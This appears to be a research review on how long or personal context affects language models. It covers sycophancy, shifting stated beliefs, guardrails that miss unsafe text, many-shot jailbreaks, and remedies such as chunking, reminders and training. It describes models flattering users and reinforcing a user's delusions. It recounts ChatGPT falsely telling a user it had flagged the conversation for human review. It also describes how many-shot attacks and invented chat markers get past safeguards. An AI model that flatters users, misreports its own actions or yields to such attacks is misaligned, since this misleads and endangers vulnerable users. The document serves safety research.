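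Personal chat raised agreement, and a stranger's chat raised it at least as much as the user's own, so the models can't just have been picking up the user's opinions. Personal conversation in general seems to raise agreement, much as coding sessions from unrelated work loosened a model's manner in *ContextEcho*.

The amount of personal chat made little difference, since about 3,000 tokens of it, scattered through the science text, had as large an effect as 32,000. The researchers tried only four proportions, so they can't tell how quickly the effect appears between zero and 10 percent. The number of turns probably doesn't explain the effect either. The full personal chats averaged 226 messages, compared with 89 in the science text. But the mixture with 10 percent personal chat would have had only about a fifth more messages than the science text alone, and its rate was still 3.8 points higher.

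A one-paragraph profile of the user was the shortest addition and had the largest effect. It raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made no clear difference. The first result probably overstates the effect of profiles in ordinary use, because the fictional users are unusually easy to read and the test messages were built around their traits.

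The user's phrasing mattered more than any of these contexts. With no added context, models agreed inappropriately 34.2 percent of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 percent when the user invited it.

### When length weakens a bad influence

As in the invented example earlier, there are four conditions to compare: no added text, the profile alone, the science text alone, and both. Relative to no added text, the profile alone added 6.97 points and the science text alone subtracted 1.45. Both together would add 5.52 if their effects simply summed, but they added only 2.42. Length strengthened persuasion in the invented example, whereas here 32,000 tokens of science text reduced the profile's effect by 44 percent.

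Dilution and distance are both plausible explanations, since the profile was at the start and the question at the end. The science text may also have lowered agreement by showing the model an assistant that corrects mistakes, but this seems too weak to explain the whole result, at least if it lowers agreement by about the same proportion with and without a profile. Without a profile, the rate fell from about 21.6 to 20.1 percent. The same proportional fall would have taken the rate with a profile from 28.5 to about 26.5 percent, but it dropped to about 24.

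Length can't be the whole explanation either. All the long contexts had about the same number of tokens, but the profile added nearly 4 points after purely scientific text and only 2 when a tenth of the text was the user's own chat. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the chat had already given the model much of what was in the profile. That can't explain why the profile also had less effect after a stranger's chat. Dilution, distance or the competing description of a user may have been responsible in that case.

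Moving the profile to the end of the science text would help separate these causes, because it would restore the profile's position without changing the total length. The study also tested only one long context length, with the models' reasoning turned off, so its results may not hold at 300,000 tokens or for a model that reasons before it answers.

The result implies that if a chatbot service puts a stored user profile at the start of every session, the profile's influence may be greatest on the first message of a new chat. A user who suspects flattery and opens a new chat for a second opinion might then get a more agreeable answer, unless they also turn the memory off.

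### Real users and their memory profiles

Fictional users reveal information about themselves more neatly than real users do. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 38 American students a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini and asked them to use it as they normally would for two weeks. The students averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens each, and their histories ranged from 4,379 to 116,129 tokens.

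The researchers then gave five models a student's history followed by one of ten requests for advice. They adapted the requests from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only cases where the forum had decided that the person was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models had to answer in 75 words or fewer, which limits the answer-length problem that Keough found in the Gemini audit.

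For comparison, the researchers filled the context with unrelated conversations, matched in length to each student's history. These came from UltraChat, a collection of short exchanges about facts and writing tasks that ChatGPT generated. In another condition, the models received only a short memory profile based on the history and an instruction to personalize the answer. The table gives the change in percentage points.

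| Model | Rate with no context | Unrelated chats | User's own history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | No rise reported | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No rise reported | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |

Unlike the Meta study, this one found that neutral text made some models more agreeable. Unrelated chats had about as much effect as the student's own history on GPT-4.1 Mini, and three-quarters as much on Gemini. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites the study as evidence that context can increase sycophancy "independent of content", and infers that a session's length itself adds risk.

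The data don't fully support that inference. The memory profiles were far shorter than the histories but had much larger effects in three of the models, and neither had much effect on GPT-5.1. The unrelated chats may not have been neutral, because they contain thousands of tokens of ChatGPT obligingly doing what people ask. A few hundred tokens of the same chats might have had the same effect, but the study didn't test that. Its regression also leaves out the length of each history, although the longest was more than 25 times the shortest.

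Llama's results are especially hard to interpret. Jain and colleagues excluded 55 percent of its unrelated contexts and 38 percent of its user histories because the model produced gibberish after them. This left a different selection of contexts in each group, so the gap between 15 and 25 points might not reflect what the contexts contained. The gibberish itself is better evidence of lost ability than of flattery.

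The memory result also has a confound, since no condition told the models to personalize without giving them a profile. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. In the Meta study, a plain description of the user was enough to raise agreement, which suggests that the instruction isn't essential.

The two studies probably disagree about neutral text because they used different text, models and questions. A page of solved equations sets a different example for the model than a page of friendly help with writing. It's also easier to tell someone that a factual claim is false than that they behaved badly toward a friend. Averaging over 14 models could also have hidden increases like those in Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini.

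In a separate test, the students rated how closely explanations of political issues matched their own views. Adding a student's history did not significantly change the average rating for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 Mini. But the explanations did lean toward the student's views when the model could infer those views correctly. On a four-point scale, ratings were a quarter to half a point higher when the model inferred the student's politics very well than when it couldn't infer them at all. This mirroring depends on how much the conversation reveals about the student's politics, which is very little in a long history about statistics homework.

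### Changes in a model's stated beliefs

A model can agree with a user in one answer without adopting a new position. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two opposing statements, gave them a task that filled the context, and then asked again. Here "belief" means only the model's choice, and the shift is the percentage of answers that changed sides.

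In the debates, two models from different companies argued opposite positions on moral dilemmas and on whether to answer risky requests. In the reading task, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about a conservative or progressive figure and then answered 51 political questions. In the research task, a model searched for material and wrote a report. The researchers also measured behaviour by giving the model tools or options that implied a position. For example, a model that supports veganism might be expected to choose a vegan restaurant.

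| Model | Debate: answers | Debate: actions | Reading: answers | Reading: actions | Research: answers | Research: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 8.1% |

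GPT-5's shift of 54.7 percent came after ten rounds of debate. On a scale from 0 to 100, its ratings moved an average of 29 points away from the side it had started on, so the shift wasn't limited to cases where it had been nearly undecided. Grok 4's shift of 27.2 percent came from reading alone.

The models often changed their actions too, but these changes didn't closely match the changes in their answers. In the debates, GPT-5 changed its answers more than its actions, while Claude did the reverse. Geng and colleagues describe the two measures as related but not interchangeable. Even when a model's answers and actions changed about equally often, they may not have changed on the same questions.

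The study varied the length of the persuasive text but had no neutral text of the same length for comparison, so it can't measure a length effect directly. Over 2 to 10 rounds of persuasion, GPT-5's and Claude's stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off, while their actions kept changing. The early change in beliefs fits a response to the arguments better than a response to length. The later change in actions could come from more tokens, more arguments or the models' own concessions.

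The researchers also varied the length of the reading from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. Longer excerpts from two conservative works generally produced larger shifts, while any shift from two progressive works usually came early. The researchers had picked these four works because the works produced visible changes. Each longer excerpt also contained more of the author's argument as well as more tokens.

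Geng and colleagues give better evidence about length by testing which sentences matter. In selected works, they found the sentences closest in meaning to each of ten political topics. They then either blanked out those sentences or showed the model only those sentences. Grok changed 90 percent of its answers after reading the full conservative works, and the same share when the 200 most relevant sentences were blanked out. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific statements on the topic.

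But Grok also changed 77 percent of its answers after reading only the ten most relevant sentences, and 90 percent after reading fifty. A few dozen sentences therefore worked as well as a whole book, at least for these works, which is hard to explain if the shift depends on a long context. DeepSeek's results were small and irregular, and with about 30 cases per condition, one changed answer moves the percentage by more than 3 points.

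Some of the changed answers may be noise. GPT-5 changed 13.5 percent of its answers after reading, but the net movement was only 7.2 points toward the conservative side after conservative works and 1.4 points toward the progressive side after progressive ones. If every change had been in the direction of the text, the net movement would have equaled the total share of changed answers. On these averages, roughly a third of the changes went against what GPT-5 had just read. Persuasion can't explain those changes, but chance or some disturbance from the long text could.

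### When should a model change its answer?

Much of GPT-5's shift in the debates could have been reasonable. The researchers chose risky requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse, and they report that Claude often persuaded its opponent that a request was harmful. A model that becomes more cautious after hearing about a danger has changed its stated belief without weakening its safeguards. The moral dilemmas often have no settled answer, so a good argument could reasonably change a model's answer in either direction.

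GPT-5 changed 72.7 percent of its answers when the other model offered relevant facts, and 64.4 percent when that model relied on endorsements by prominent people. With appeals to values, social norms or empathy, it changed between 60.8 and 65.7 percent. An endorsement can be weak evidence about a question of fact, but it gives little reason to think an action is right. If GPT-5 had been weighing reasons carefully, facts should have had a much larger advantage.

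Reading a one-sided book raises a different problem, because the author has selected the evidence and a careful reader allows for what was left out. It can be reasonable for a model to move a little toward a well-argued book, but not toward whichever book it happened to read last, especially when the books are well known and their arguments were probably in its training data.

Researchers could test whether a model responds to the quality of the arguments by presenting both sides in both orders. If it does, its final view should be about the same either way, rather than favoring whichever side came last. Researchers could also replace good arguments with bad ones of the same length. If both cause equally large shifts, the model is responding to something other than the merits.

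This distinction affects how seriously to take the percentages as a warning. A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on a test of belief shift but would be useless for checking one's reasoning. The sycophancy studies partly avoid this problem by using claims that call for correction, or cases where many people had judged the user to be in the wrong.

### The million-word transcript

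Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no history of mental illness, began by discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT and in May 2025 came to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. The conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours, according to Fortune (2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the transcript with Brooks's permission. He reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that ChatGPT led Brooks to think that the world's fate was in his hands and that signals from his future self proved he couldn't die.

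The transcript can't show that the conversation's length wore down the model's judgment, even though this looks like a clear case of it. By the time ChatGPT made its most extreme statements, the conversation was full of claims about the discovery, Brooks was asking different questions than he had at the start, and the model's own replies had accumulated. In an account of several such cases, Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues note that ChatGPT assured Brooks more than fifty times that his discovery was real. Each assurance gave Brooks a reason to continue and, while it remained in the context, gave the model an example to follow.

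The conversation was also much longer than the context. A million words is roughly 1.25 to 1.7 million tokens, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, had a context window of 128,000 tokens. If Brooks was using that model, its context could never have held more than about a tenth of the conversation at once. After the window filled up, further messages changed what the context contained but couldn't make it any longer.

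Brooks escaped the delusion with help from Google's Gemini. A fresh context may explain Gemini's better judgment, but Gemini was also a different model and hadn't spent weeks telling Brooks that he was right, so its scepticism doesn't identify the cause either.

Adler describes another failure that may have had little to do with length. When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review, and repeated this when Brooks asked if it was true, but it had no ability to flag conversations. Brooks had just rejected the story ChatGPT had been supporting for weeks, so a tendency to agree with the latest message explains the reply better than a growing commitment to the earlier conversation. The same false claim could easily occur in a short chat.

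### Replaying harmful conversations

Replaying a transcript can separate some of these causes. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm. They stopped each conversation at many points, asked a model for the next reply, and varied how many earlier messages it could read. When the user mentioned suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 percent of the time, and 41.1 percent of the time when they could read 350 more earlier messages.

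This is close to the hotline example in OpenAI's post. The researchers also tried to adjust for how often the model's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. After this adjustment, another 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 points and of replies that encouraged a close relationship by about 6. The effect on sycophancy was not distinguishable from zero. Conversation length can therefore matter even when earlier replies of the same kind don't explain the effect.

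But the extra messages were the user's own story, and the study has no version that replaces them with neutral text. It adjusts for what the assistant had been doing but not for what the user had been saying. A hundred earlier messages about a secret mission could therefore affect the model through their content as well as their length.

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same invented conversation with a user who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. The models answered worrying messages, such as a plan to stop psychiatric medication, with no prior conversation, after 50 turns, and after all 116 turns (about 30,000 tokens). Human raters scored the risk of each answer from 0 to 3, and GPT-4o's score rose from 0.77 to 1.50 and then 2.12. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as the conversation grew, challenging the delusion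 and referring the user to outside help more often.

The comparison uses only 12 messages at each length, with one answer per model. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises it for using few models and a loosely controlled script, although every model received the same transcript. Length and content grew together here too. But length alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise in risk, because GPT-4o lost only a few points of accuracy after 30,000 blank tokens in Du and colleagues' experiment.

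The two safer models had more evidence that the user was ill by turn 116 than at the start, and their answers changed accordingly. Claude often used the relationship established in the transcript to make its warning easier to accept. It also took responsibility for earlier replies that had encouraged the delusion, although another model had written them.

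## Which remedies work, and what do they show about the cause?

A remedy can also test an explanation. If it removes one suspected cause, changes nothing else and restores the behaviour, that cause becomes more likely. Most remedies are less precise. For example, a reminder can make a model more cautious regardless of what made it less cautious. The table shows what each remedy changes.

| Remedy | Fewer tokens | Relevant text closer to the answer | More attention to relevant text | New content |
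|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting the evidence, then answering from that alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Checking a text in chunks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reweighting attention | No | No | Yes | No |
| Reminders | No | Yes | Probably | Often |
| Compaction | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | A summary |
| Training | No | No | Possibly | No |

Only reweighting attention changes a single factor, so it can reveal the most about the cause, even if other remedies work better.

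### Answering from a shorter input

Du and colleagues asked the model to recite the evidence it needed from the long input, then gave it a new prompt containing only that evidence and the question, much as if the user had opened a new chat. The table shows Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics problems (the GSM8K test set), with essays as padding.

| Tokens of padding | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
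|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving directly | 70.6% | 49.3% | 43.4% | 41.6% | 35.5% |
| Reciting, then solving | 76.2% | 71.4% | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% |

Accuracy nearly doubled at the longest length, a gain of 31 points. About 6 of those points may have nothing to do with length, because reciting helped almost that much when there was no padding. The rest can't be attributed to shortening the prompt alone, because the new prompt also removes the essays' distracting content. Distraction probably accounts for the smaller part, though, because blank space harmed Mistral almost as much as essays did on these problems.

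GPT-4o gained much less from reciting. On two question-answering tasks from *RULER*, in which the model has to find the answer among many documents, reciting added at most 4 points, and it didn't help more with longer inputs. On the harder task, accuracy fell by about 8 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens either way, from 71.2 percent to 63.2 without reciting and from 73.2 to 65.4 with it. If GPT-4o had been finding the evidence and then misusing it, reciting should have made the decline smaller. It may instead have had trouble finding the right documents, which reciting can't fix because the model still has to search the long input. Du and colleagues reported no results for small open models on these tasks because failed retrieval made reciting worse than answering directly.

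The experiment didn't test refusals, but a chatbot could handle a worrying request the same way, by copying it into a fresh context and answering it there. This would remove the user's repeated insistence and the model's concessions along with the extra tokens, so if the model then refused, we couldn't tell which of the three had made it comply earlier. The fresh context would also lack any warning signs from earlier messages, which seem to have helped GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 respond more safely to a deluded user.

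### Chunks and sharper attention

*LongGuard* tested two remedies for guardrails that miss unsafe text in long inputs. Chunked detection splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guardrail on each piece and labels the whole input unsafe if any piece is flagged. Head sharpening keeps the input whole and changes the few attention heads that most consistently favour unsafe text, dividing their scores by a number below one before the softmax. Dividing by 0.5, for example, doubles the gap between a relevant token's score and the others.

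The researchers used part of their data to choose settings for each guardrail and input length, then tested six guardrails on the rest and on four other test sets. Chunking raised the average score by 22 percentage points, from 62 to 84, and sharpening raised it by 13. Chunking added 40 points for one of Nvidia's guardrails but none for PolyGuard, which already worked well on long inputs. Two of the five test sets contain only attacks, so a guardrail that flagged everything would score 100 percent on them.

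The main test includes safe text as well, and its score (F1) falls when a guardrail misses unsafe text or wrongly flags too much safe text. As inputs grew from 250 to 32,000 words, the average score fell from 82.7 to 40.2 with no remedy, but only from 81.7 to 78.1 when the input was split into 256-word chunks. This result fits dilution and a length effect equally well, because an unsafe passage makes up a much larger share of a chunk than of the whole input, and each chunk is also short.

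Chunking also gives the guardrail more chances to answer "unsafe", an effect that has little to do with either explanation. With the chosen settings, false alarms on the main test rose from 16.9 to 29.4 percent of safe texts. When the researchers cut 32,000-word texts into 64-word chunks, the guardrails wrongly flagged 75 percent of the safe ones. With the chosen settings, the guardrails also processed about three times as many tokens on 32,000-word texts as they did without chunking.

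Sharpening is better evidence about the cause, because the guardrail still reads every token in its original position. The setting that worked best on the longest texts raised the score by 1 point at 250 words, 14 points at 4,000 and 16 points at 32,000. If dilution lowers the score, sharpening should help more on longer inputs, and it did. But the score still fell by 27 points between the shortest and longest inputs, compared with 42 without sharpening, so sharpening recovered only about a third of the loss. The rest could come from length, from other heads or from the crudeness of the method. Much stronger sharpening of the same heads lowered the score on the shortest texts.

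### Giving an instruction more attention

Li and colleagues applied a similar idea to system prompts. Their method, split-softmax, replaces π, the share of attention that goes to the system prompt, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. It reduces the attention to everything else so that the total is still one. With k at 0.5, a share of 10 percent becomes 32 percent, and a share of 50 percent becomes 71 percent. The proportional increase is therefore largest when the prompt has lost the most attention.

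They compared split-softmax with two other methods on LLaMA2-chat-70B. One repeats the system prompt before the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. All three methods made the model follow its instructions better but also lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax generally made the model follow its instructions at least as well as the other methods did.

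Split-softmax did better than repetition in the early rounds, but worse in the later ones. If lost attention were the main cause of drift, we would expect split-softmax to do especially well late in the conversation, when the prompt has lost the most attention. Repetition also brings the instruction closer to the answer, so its later advantage might point to distance as a cause. The comparison used only five system prompts, in 20 pairings, so it can't settle the question. Extra attention could also make a model follow an instruction more closely even if something else had caused the drift.

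### What reminders change

Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange of about 78 tokens between a coding session and the test question. One user message reminded the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and another gave an example of a bare one-line command. The assistant acknowledged both. They used exchanges of the same shape on other subjects as placebos. The table shows how closely Claude Sonnet 5 then kept to the usual assistant manner, on the scale from 0 to 3.

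| Text inserted | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| The reminder | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions, before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

An exchange unrelated to personas, about converting kilometres to metres, gave about a third of the reminder's benefit. The reminder's content probably explains the rest, and that content comes close to supplying the right answer. For example, one test question is about the model's favourite programming language, and it comes just after a reminder that the model has no aesthetic preferences.

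The reminder also worked on a model that hadn't drifted. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.9 after both real sessions and meaningless filler, so the content of the sessions hadn't changed its manner. With the reminder, it scored 2.77. The reminder seems to make models more reserved in general, so its success doesn't show why other models had become less reserved.

Varying the reminder's position gives better evidence about distance. With the reminder about being an assistant in the system prompt, at the far end of the context, four Claude models got 80 to 90 percent of the improvement they got from the full reminder next to the question. Sonnet 5's score also stayed close to the maximum when about 100 more messages from the session followed the reminder. Distance therefore seems to matter little for this behaviour, at least in contexts of about 7,500 tokens.

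On strict output formats, such as a data table with an exact header, the reminder did no better than a placebo. Sonnet 5 followed the format 82.1 percent of the time with no insertion, 90.2 percent with the reminder and 89.4 percent with the placebo unit conversions. Nearly all the failures without a reminder were correct answers wrapped in an unwanted code block. Any recent example of short, exact output seems to help, which fits the idea that models imitate what is in their context. This benefit faded over the next 100 messages, unlike the change in persona.

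*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested the timing of reminders separately from their content. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. Every four turns, judge models rated the student's behaviour on 18 symptoms. Some conversations had reminders on a fixed schedule, and others had them only when the ratings moved far enough from their starting point.

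Waiting for drift before reminding the model didn't work noticeably better than reminding it on a schedule. The reminder's content mattered more than its timing. Repeating the full description of the student reduced drift by 35 to 38 percent, and a two-sentence reminder to follow the original description reduced it by 22 to 27 percent. The short reminder helped even though it left the description at the start of the context, so the model must still have been able to use the description but had been using it too little.

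Repeating the full description counters both distance and dilution, yet most of the drift remained. This suggests that neither fully explains the drift, but the evidence is weak because each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply.

The most effective remedy was an instruction written for the specific behaviour that had drifted, which reduced drift by 87 percent. A separate model wrote the instruction based on which symptoms the simulated student was showing too much or too little. The same judges then measured the result using the same symptoms. This is a good way to keep a simulated student in character, but it would probably work whether the drift came from context length, dilution or the friend's replies.

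### Why compaction doesn't reset drift

If every extra token added a little drift, compaction should reverse much of it by shortening the context. Ding and colleagues found no such reversal. In the session they studied most closely, drift in four Claude models rose after a compaction about as often as it fell. Across all 169 compactions, drift changed by an average of −0.03 points, which was within their equivalence margin of 0.08.

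This counts against the view that token count alone causes drift, since removing tokens should then remove drift too. It fits better with their finding that drift appears early and then stays about the same. A summary of coding work is still about coding work, so it may preserve whatever had changed the model's manner.

However, this result is weaker evidence than it appears. The average drift in these sessions was 0.165 points, so compaction could have removed almost half of it without the change exceeding the margin. The result also comes from tests in which the model's context included only about 7,500 tokens of the session, so the context may have been about as long after a compaction as before. Finally, the researchers measured drift against filler of the same length, so any effect that length had on both the sessions and the filler would already have cancelled out.

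Compaction doesn't reliably restore a model's usual manner. It can also remove instructions that still matter, which led to broken rules in *Governance Decay*.

### Training on long inputs

Training changes the model but not the length of the input. If a trained model responds safely to the same long input, length can't have made a safe response impossible.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety: Enhance Safety for Long-Context LLMs*, built 17,000 training examples averaging 40,900 tokens. (Lu and colleagues' test set, also called LongSafety, is a separate project.) Each example pairs a long context and a question with a safe answer. The context may be harmless, partly harmful or, as in a many-shot attack, entirely harmful.

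The researchers trained six open models with up to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about similarly long contexts. Each question had one safe option, one unsafe option that showed awareness of the danger, and two options that represented a failure to understand the task or to find the relevant information.

After training, all six models chose the safe option more often, by 3 to 15 percentage points. Safety on short inputs also improved, with the average over two tests rising from 41 to 52 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 34 to 61 percent for Qwen2.5 7B. Average scores for general ability didn't fall on short or long inputs, although the researchers didn't test in-context learning separately.

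To test whether the long contexts mattered, they also trained models on the same questions and answers without those contexts. Both versions of the training included ordinary long-document tasks. The table gives the share of safe choices on long inputs.

| Model | Before training | Trained without the long safety contexts | Trained with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2% | 50.4% | 54.5% |
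| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.4% | 59.1% | 63.7% |

More than 60 percent of the gain came without any long safety examples. Much of the models' original difficulty therefore seems to have been with the kind of question, regardless of length. The remaining 4 to 5 points could come from practice at unfamiliar lengths or from learning to pick out harmful text among harmless text. With 1,000 questions, a gap of this size is close to the margin of error.

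The answer options also roughly separate the ability to detect harm from the disposition to respond safely. In the main training run, which didn't include the ordinary long-document tasks, the rate at which Llama chose options that showed awareness of the danger rose from 63 to 72 percent, but the safe share of those choices hardly changed, from 69 to 70 percent. For Qwen, the awareness rate rose from 71 to 76 percent and the safe share from 73 to 87 percent. The same training seems to have mainly helped Llama detect harm, while making Qwen more likely to respond safely to the harm it detected. The gains might be smaller in ordinary use, because choosing a safe option is easier than writing a safe answer.

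### Training against many-shot attacks

Anil and colleagues found that training on many-shot attacks raised the number of examples an attacker needed but didn't change how quickly extra examples helped. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reports a better result for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained it on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations, attacks that end with a proper refusal, and number sequences that the model could continue only by learning from examples.

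After 48 examples of harmful answers, the original model responded appropriately to 54 to 56 percent of requests, depending on the judge, while the trained model did so for 98 percent. When the examples showed an assistant insulting the user, training raised the rate of appropriate responses from 3 or 4 percent to between 97 and 100 percent. After training, the likelihood of a bad answer also rose more slowly as examples were added, and for some kinds of attack it did not rise at all.

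A simpler defence in the same study provides stronger evidence about the cause. Chat models use special markers to tell the user's text from the assistant's, and a service can strip these from whatever a user pastes in. The attacker then has to invent replacements. Stripping the markers alone raised the original model's rate of appropriate answers from about 55 to 99 percent on the first kind of attack, although the prompt still contained just as many harmful examples. A change in length can't plausibly explain such a large difference. The model seems to follow the examples much more readily when they look like an assistant's real replies. The researchers suspect that a small model may also have failed to understand the invented markers. The defence worked much less well against insults.

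The training did not measurably harm in-context learning. The trained model did as well as the original on a task that required working out a rule from up to 64 examples. It also refused fewer harmless requests and scored about the same on a standard test of conversation. The clearest drawback was in long, ordinary conversations, where two judge models rated the original's replies better 53 percent of the time and the trained model's better about 20 percent of the time. The researchers attribute this mainly to style.

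It is less clear that the protection lasts in longer inputs. The tests stopped at about 8,000 tokens, which the paper gives as the model's limit. The researchers roughly project that one kind of attack would begin to work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B accepts 128,000 tokens, so an attack of that length would fit.
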